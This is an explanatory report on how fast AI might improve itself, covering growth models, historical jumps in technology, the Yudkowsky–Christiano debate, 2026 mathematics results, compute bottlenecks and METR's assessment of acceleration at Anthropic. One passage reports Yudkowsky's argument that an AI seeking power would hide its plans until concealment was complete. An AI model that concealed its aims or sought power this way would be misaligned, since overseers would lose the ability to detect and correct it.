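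Some measures could become infinite without anything remarkable happening. An AI that gets 99% of its answers right makes one mistake in every 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one in every 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by the time they take a person, could become infinite in much the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon might still be slow to learn or lack creativity.

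Ord compares this to the history of black holes. The first mathematical description of one, in 1916, contained infinities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the horizon came from their choice of coordinates.

A vertical asymptote can remain after a change of scale. If A becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too, so researchers can ask whether there is an asymptote without first deciding which of the two is the better measure of intelligence. But they must choose a measure before they can say whether growth is faster than exponential.

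### Very fast growth without an asymptote

A minimum generation time would keep growth from reaching infinity in Solomonoff's example, but growth might keep most of its speed. Each generation in his loop is one doubling, so the minimum generation time is also the minimum doubling time. In the table, the doubling times start at 24, 12 and 6 months, as in his example, but stop shrinking once they reach a minimum.

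| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Infinite | | |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 8,192 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |

Davidson and his colleagues think it takes about three months to train a new model. With that limit, computers would still become 16 times as fast every year. With a one-year limit, progress would only be twice as fast as before AI took over. Growth stays finite in both cases, but most people would call only the first an explosion.

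Ord expects something like the three-month row, followed by a plateau. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time stops falling, growth could become exponential at a much faster rate than before, until it nears the limit of what better software or hardware can achieve. A hyperbola might describe the first of these phases well but not the later ones.

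This makes it difficult to tell from data whether growth is approaching an asymptote. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never become infinite. Many people would nevertheless see a hyperbola in the first three months of data.

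Growth can be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress would arrive every year, though the curve would have the same shape as before. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new system.

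## Do technologies advance in jumps or along trends?

The curves in these growth models are smooth, so they don't show how often a real technology leaves its trend altogether. The research group AI Impacts spent several years collecting historical cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

### Ten large jumps

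The group measured a jump as Barnett does, in years of progress at the earlier rate. At each new record, they extended the previous data as a straight line or an exponential, depending on its shape. A jump of more than 100 years counted as large. Grace called a jump "robust" if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events were both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Before and after |
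|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | 13 metres to 62.5 metres |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First and second transatlantic telegraphs | 1858, 1866 | Time for a short message to cross the Atlantic | More than a week to less than a day |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
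| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times as fast as the best liner |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Far beyond the earlier trend |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power compared with TNT | About 2 times to about 4,500 times |
| Intercontinental missile | 1958 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 14 hours to 24 minutes, Moscow to New York |
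| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | About 30 kelvin to over 90 |

Another five events moved a trend 10 to 100 years ahead. In 48 more cases, a trend moved at least ten years ahead of the group's best guess, but the earlier data were too patchy or erratic for this to mean much.

Before nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power. Grace suggests four possible reasons for the leap. Christiano also mentions two of them, the new source of energy and the need for a minimum amount of material. The other two are that the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and that physicists saw the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same job, so there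 may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

The superconductor also came from a surprising discovery in basic science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Most of the other cases involved no such discovery.

Some jumps happened because a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. But it could not cross an ocean, so it could not compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Aircraft kept getting faster, and by the time one could cross the Atlantic non-stop, it was four times as fast as a ship. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted that jump.

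Other jumps came from sacrificing everything else to improve one feature. The Paris Gun was inaccurate and fired a small payload, and the *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds. Counting small and doubtful jumps, trends in a single feature of a product, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's claim that jumps are rarer where many people are working on what matters most, although Grace had not tested that directly.

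Whether a technology appears to jump can also depend on the curve fitted to past progress. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that goes to infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

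### From cases to a base rate

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. This figure, which Grace treats as an upper bound, is probably too high for technology in general, because the group went looking for jumps and offered a bounty for suggestions.

She also reports that a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any given year, or about 1% over a decade, but that large jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. The 14% figure is more useful for asking whether AI will reach human-level ability in a jump, because that question is about how AI gets to a certain level, not about any particular year. The same selection of cases weakens this figure too.

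Nuño Sempere, who did his own study of such jumps, estimated that they occur in 24% of technologies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. He saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and researchers had already had sixty years to find the easy breakthroughs. A jump near human level is also a narrower prediction than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

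A starting estimate of a 5% to 15% chance of a sudden jump therefore seems reasonable. Anyone who is confident that one will happen needs an argument specific to AI, but the chance is too high to dismiss.

Measuring jumps in years of progress can miss important ones in a field that moves as quickly as AI. AI went from failing to multiply numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If all that progress had happened overnight, it would have been a jump of about three years, well below the ten-year minimum for AI Impacts' smallest category. The group found no substantial jumps in computer chess or image recognition, but a jump too small for them to count could still leave no time to prepare.

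Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature reached about 125 kelvin within a year or so. She had not checked this pattern carefully, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a pause.

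### Yudkowsky and Christiano on trends

In an online chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected passage by passage to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff, and the two then argued about it directly. Christiano started from the view that getting a technology to work usually takes a lot of effort, and that large rewards usually attract more people to the problem, so he expects weaker versions to come first and trusts trends.

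Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect, or even 10%. An hour before Fermi's reactor became critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew a fifth as fast as the final one. He asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

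He argued that technology has to produce ability, and ability then has to produce effects in the world. A smooth trend at one stage may not produce a smooth trend at the next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, though the rate of improvement is the same.

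Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the effects of AI in particular might arrive suddenly. First, regulators could keep useful but imperfect systems, such as self-driving cars, out of the economy for years. Second, an AI that wanted to seize power would have no reason to act until it could hide everything it was doing. Hiding 95% would not be enough, so the last small improvement would change its behaviour completely.

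Christiano assumed progress would be smooth unless there was a strong reason to think otherwise. Yudkowsky thought this was a specific prediction about how effort turns into results, and that it needed its own defence. He had already argued, using chips as an example, that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience as much time in about 21 hours as passed between Socrates' birth and Turing's death, and he saw no reason why their next generation of chips should still take a year and a half.

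Christiano cited chess programs, ships and world output as examples of progress along trends, while Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the Go program that was far stronger than any before it, as examples of jumps. AI Impacts' list contains cases of both kinds. The historical record could not settle the debate, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI is more like chess or more like nuclear weapons.

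### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction that would test their views before it was too late to matter. Yudkowsky suggested three events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end, so the money would be of little use to him. Christiano did not expect the other two events either. He also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled early enough.

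Both men expected AI to improve quickly and become extremely powerful, and they disagreed mainly about the last few years before that happened. Ordinary progress before those years was therefore weak evidence for either view.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 under contest conditions. Christiano's was 8%, and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth and last.

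In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won, though his own more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, was correct for both systems.

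The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figures as on Christiano's. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano only slightly, by about 1.1 to 1. Even a two-to-one shift is probably too much, because neither man had thought about the question for long. One reader who took Yudkowsky's side believed that most people in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%, so the bet may have tested Christiano's knowledge of the field more than his view of takeoff.

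Christiano had explained in advance that a win would reveal little about trends, because AI theorem proving had almost no earlier trend to extend, few people had invested in it, and it had little economic value. His argument for gradual progress applies to crowded and valuable fields. He still wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradually making models larger. He expected to change his mind less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, and that is how it won.

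### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

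The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the suddenness often came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than nine-tenths of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When they scored some of the same tasks by how close each answer came to being correct, the improvement looked gradual.

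Suppose that each generation of a model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last, and that a task counts as solved only if every step is right.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no progress for two generations and then rapid success. The short task would show the improvement much earlier.

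Some sudden gains come from how tasks are scored, but others are real. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their errors in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that some of these thresholds can be predicted. By giving smaller models extra training on a task, they could estimate when larger models would begin to manage it without that training, though only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power.

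A sudden gain on a pass-or-fail score can matter even when a score that gives partial credit shows gradual improvement. In mathematics, for example, one false step invalidates a proof, so the pass-or-fail score measures what people want.

### The mathematics results of 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are the largest test of these ideas so far. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. At the average pace of those 34 years, the same progress would have taken more than three decades, which would put it in the middle category on AI Impacts' scale, between 10 and 100 years.

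The size of the jump depends on which problems one counts. Before AI became good at solving open problems, mathematicians were already settling less famous ones much faster than famous ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems left by mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of them years earlier. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. At the Erdős pace, settling that many would have taken about five and a half years. This comparison is rough because the two lists differ in difficulty, but it gives a much smaller jump than counting only famous problems.

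AI's ability seems to have climbed through several levels before the count shot up:

- After the Olympiad medals in July 2025, mathematicians who had dismissed AI began to try it, and by Quanta Magazine's account in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they were soon using it to prove new results.
- In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the hardest problems AI could solve were, overall, at about the level of a contest.
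- Before the summer's largest results, The Decoder reported that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems.
- In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about systems of polynomial equations that, according to Fortune (2026), had defeated mathematicians since 1939.
- OpenAI's Astra model then solved ten major problems before its release, and the 372 results followed in October.

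This looks more like a very steep climb than a single leap. The number of open problems solved by AI is also likely to rise suddenly. An open problem is one that people have failed to solve, so an AI can improve for years without solving any. Once it passes the best mathematicians in some respect, it has decades of accumulated problems to try. Likewise, aircraft improved for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic in 1919 and affected the trend in crossing speeds.

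The number of solutions also depends on how many problems a company decides to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of these and proved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can work through a long list of problems that no group of mathematicians would have had time for. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions.

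There is some evidence that ability itself jumped. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI tried the ten problems because it had seen a "substantial jump in scientific reasoning". Mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one of the October results had seemed like "complete science fiction". But surprise is weak evidence of a jump, because people who judge AI by famous problems would see little change until it began to solve them.

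The result that astonished Santens concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie beyond a fixed distance from that line, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the possible region. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without proving the whole hypothesis. The complete proof came from Anthropic on 20 November. The weaker result came first, as Christiano would predict, but only by about six weeks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that precursors exist but leave little time to react.

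The best explanation is probably that AI's mathematical ability rose very quickly and passed a threshold, while companies also began to try far more problems. To rule out a jump between one model and the next, researchers would need to give successive models the same open problems and computing power. OpenAI's published success rates do not allow this comparison. The company announced a rate of 45% before the October release, and the later figure of 9% presumably reflects a different choice of problems rather than a weaker model.

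The results have not yet produced a comparable jump outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. Someone watching world output for signs of a takeoff would have seen nothing unusual the week OpenAI released the results.

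## Would harder problems and scarce computing power stop the loop?

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Training uses chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed. Forecasts of such an explosion therefore depend on how quickly useful ideas become harder to find, and on whether extra researchers can make up for the fixed supply of chips. The time needed to train each new model is a smaller limit.

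### How fast the ideas run out

On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if software efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number of doublings is called r, so r must be above 1. AI does not yet do all the research, so Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown.

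The speed of improvement differs greatly between fields. Studies estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 9 or 16 months. For translation it halved every 4 to 6 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. For language models the estimate was 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14, while the price of running a language model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months.

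Eth and Davidson settled on six months for language models. They thought eight months was too slow because that figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and 3.6 months was too fast because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits.

The choice has a large effect on r. When research effort doubles every ten months, r is 1.25 if efficiency doubles every eight months, 1.7 if it doubles every six months, and 2.8 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson also want to count new abilities, which they think matter more than savings in computing power. They treat a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. Counting new abilities probably raises r, but it is hard to measure how many doublings they are worth.

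In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made their own estimates for several branches of AI. The table shows these alongside estimates that Karthik Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, collected or added in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
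| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards acceleration but does not establish it.

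Software could still improve rapidly for a year if r were below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together. If r were 3 instead, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

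### What the growth in chips may hide

All these estimates come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to research may have come from the chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so researchers limited to 2012 computers would have gained much less from it. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical figures suggest.

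Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the size of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, changes that depend on scale contributed 2,700-fold, leaving only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. If only that remainder counted, r would be about 0.1, and the loop would fade almost at once.

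That figure is probably too low for a company that had stopped adding chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that researchers may have found methods suited to larger computers because their employers kept buying larger computers. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed stock of chips. If such methods exist, AI researchers might find them, but we can't tell from the historical record how many there are.

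Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill count the different people who have published papers in a field. This misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas the field borrowed, and it counts a student with one paper the same as a leading scientist. The error could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on whether the uncounted group grew faster or slower than the counted one.

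Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the true r could be higher. Most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, and they assume that making AI better is worth only as much as having more of it. But a brilliant researcher may find things that no number of mediocre ones would. If so, each gain in ability would expand the research workforce by more than the estimates assume.

### Bakers and ovens

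Suppose a bakery has ten bakers and one oven that is always full. Ten more bakers will bake hardly any more bread. But if they can plan the batches better, or make things that need no baking, the bakery can sell more without a second oven. Economists call this *substitution* and measure it with the elasticity of substitution.

When the elasticity is zero, each input is useless without a matching amount of the other. When it is below 1, extra bakers help at first, but the single oven limits total output. At 1 or above there is no such limit, and the higher the elasticity, the more the extra bakers add. In AI research, the bakers are the researchers, human or artificial, and the oven is the computing power for experiments.

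The next table shows how much total research effort grows if the supply of computing power stays fixed. It uses the economists' standard formula and assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
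| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 270 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

In the first case, a million times as many researchers would only double research effort, and a software explosion would be impossible however high r was. The middle case is less severe but could still stop the loop. Doubling labour would raise research effort by only half a doubling, so an r of 1.9 for labour and computing power together would become 0.95 for labour alone.

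### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to use changes in relative prices to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing gets cheaper compared with researchers' salaries and companies move their spending towards it, those companies can probably replace one with the other fairly easily.

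The first version of their calculation found that labour and computing power were substitutes, while the second found that companies needed them in nearly fixed proportions.

The results differ because the second version accounts for the growing size of the leading models. The price of a single calculation has fallen for decades, so in the first version, companies were buying more of something that was getting cheaper. But if a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest model, experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. In the second version, companies kept spending more on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not do without it.

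The data are too sparse to choose between the two. Four companies over 11 years would give 44 yearly observations, but there are fewer because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023.

Eth and Davidson's main answer to the bottleneck is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whether this works depends, again, on how large a test must be to be useful. Suppose a company uses 10,000 units of computing power to train its largest model and another 10,000 for experiments, and a useful test needs 1% as much as the largest model. Each test takes 100 units, so the company can run 100 tests. Its algorithms then become ten times as efficient, and it trains a much better model with the same 10,000 units. If a useful test still needs 1% as much as the largest model, the company can still run only 100. If smaller tests at the old level of ability are still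 informative, each needs ten units and the company can run 1,000.

There is evidence for both possibilities. Researchers have long predicted how large models will perform by extrapolating from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think AI could learn to do this better. But a small test would have made the transformer look much less important than it was. OpenAI seems to value its experiments highly, since only 10% of its 2024 research computing went into the final training runs of its products, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Scarce computing power may also explain why OpenAI's researchers later used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

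### Training time

Large training runs can take three months or longer, so even a very good new method may take that long to produce a better AI researcher. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 2, an improvement's effect could grow at most fourfold in a year if the development cycle lasts six months, and at most 16-fold if the cycle is cut to three.

A company could shorten the cycle by training for one month instead of three. On the same chips, the model would get a third of the computing power, so the algorithms would have to be three times as efficient to produce an equally good model. That improvement would take nine or ten months if efficiency doubled every six months, or about seven weeks if AI researchers had cut the doubling time to one month. Any efficiency gain the company used to train faster would not be available to train a better model.

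It could also keep improving a model it had already trained. Chan and colleagues mention this option but say it's unclear how far it can go. Training time therefore seems more likely to slow the loop than to stop it. It would hardly affect ordinary progress, but it would almost immediately limit an explosion that was supposed to take weeks.

Burtsev also shows why a limit on one company may not apply to the whole industry. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each company's loop would die out on its own, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much further improvement, so progress feeds on itself. Secrecy between companies could therefore weaken the loop as well as protect a lead.

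### Is each new model useful enough?

Three papers from the second half of 2026 tried to combine these forces. Cunningham and colleagues trace an improvement around the whole loop by multiplying three quantities: the return to research effort (r), how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

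They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling the effective computing power behind a model raised its score by about 4.5 points. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled, so they set r at 1. The loop then keeps going only if each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

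The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, AI would have had to make them almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

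However, the threshold depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, just below the estimated 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point has probably been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

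The paper adds that an acceleration could begin and then stop if AI improved only some of the steps in training a model and the others became the bottleneck. AI might also become excellent at optimizing its own algorithms but remain mediocre at most other work, so a takeoff inside AI research would not necessarily spread to the economy.

### The slower of two kinds of progress

In his October model, Tadepalli objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates *efficiency*, how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

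Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and the loop accelerates only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more and more tasks.

For efficiency, he combined four estimates into a growth rate of about 150% a year and divided it by the growth rate of research staff, using logarithmic rates for both, to get the 1.07 in the table of estimates. For capability, he used METR's time horizon and assumed that AI could do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The lengths of METR's test tasks then implied that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. After he removed the part of the trend that came from extra chips, the r for capability was 3.45.

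To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the runs in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% is not evidence about whether the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu looked for would stop the loop. Adding that bottleneck could only lower the figure. AI might also become better than any person at choosing research directions, which the model counts only as a gain in efficiency. Accounting for this fully could raise the figure.

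### How fast an explosion would be

Chan and colleagues, writing in September, ask what would happen if AI did all the research. They consider several possible obstacles, including diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training. They conclude that the evidence is mixed but consistent with an explosion. Relying on Cunningham and colleagues, they estimate that gains in research productivity have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

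Their figure of a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half comes from averaging Ho and Whitfill's results. Software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation ignores limits on computing power and data.

It also uses a surprisingly high value, 1.40, for λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel. At that value, twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Most economists would expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months, nearly twice as long as the paper's headline figure.

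### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the others came from the wider industry or nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold it back, what evidence would change the researchers' minds, how companies would use such systems, and what governments should do.

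Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

Sixteen interviewees expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said that, from inside the companies, they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some interviewees noted that believers are more likely to join these companies in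 the first place.

The split shows where people disagree, but it is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### The most useful experiment

Tadepalli most wants better data on efficiency. In his model, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But this would not show whether a company with a fixed stock of chips could sustain that rate, so a sceptic could accept the measured rate and still expect the loop to stall.

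An experiment inside an AI company could address both points. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive with people, they propose using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

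Doubling research labour is probably too small a change to show whether computing power is a hard ceiling. In the table of elasticities, doubling labour raises research effort 1.3-fold if computing power is a hard ceiling and 1.5-fold if it isn't, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises 2-fold in the first case and 270-fold in the second. A company couldn't hire 1,000 times as many people, but it could let some teams use 1,000 times as much AI labour while holding their computing power for experiments constant.

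If those teams made little more progress than the others, it would be hard to keep expecting an explosion from software alone. If they made many times more progress, and their methods still worked in the company's largest models, the shortage of computing power would no longer be a strong objection. Repeating the trial with each new model would also show how much a more capable AI adds to research, which the METR note describes as the most uncertain link in the loop.

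## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but METR could publish only part of what it relied on.

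### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

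METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

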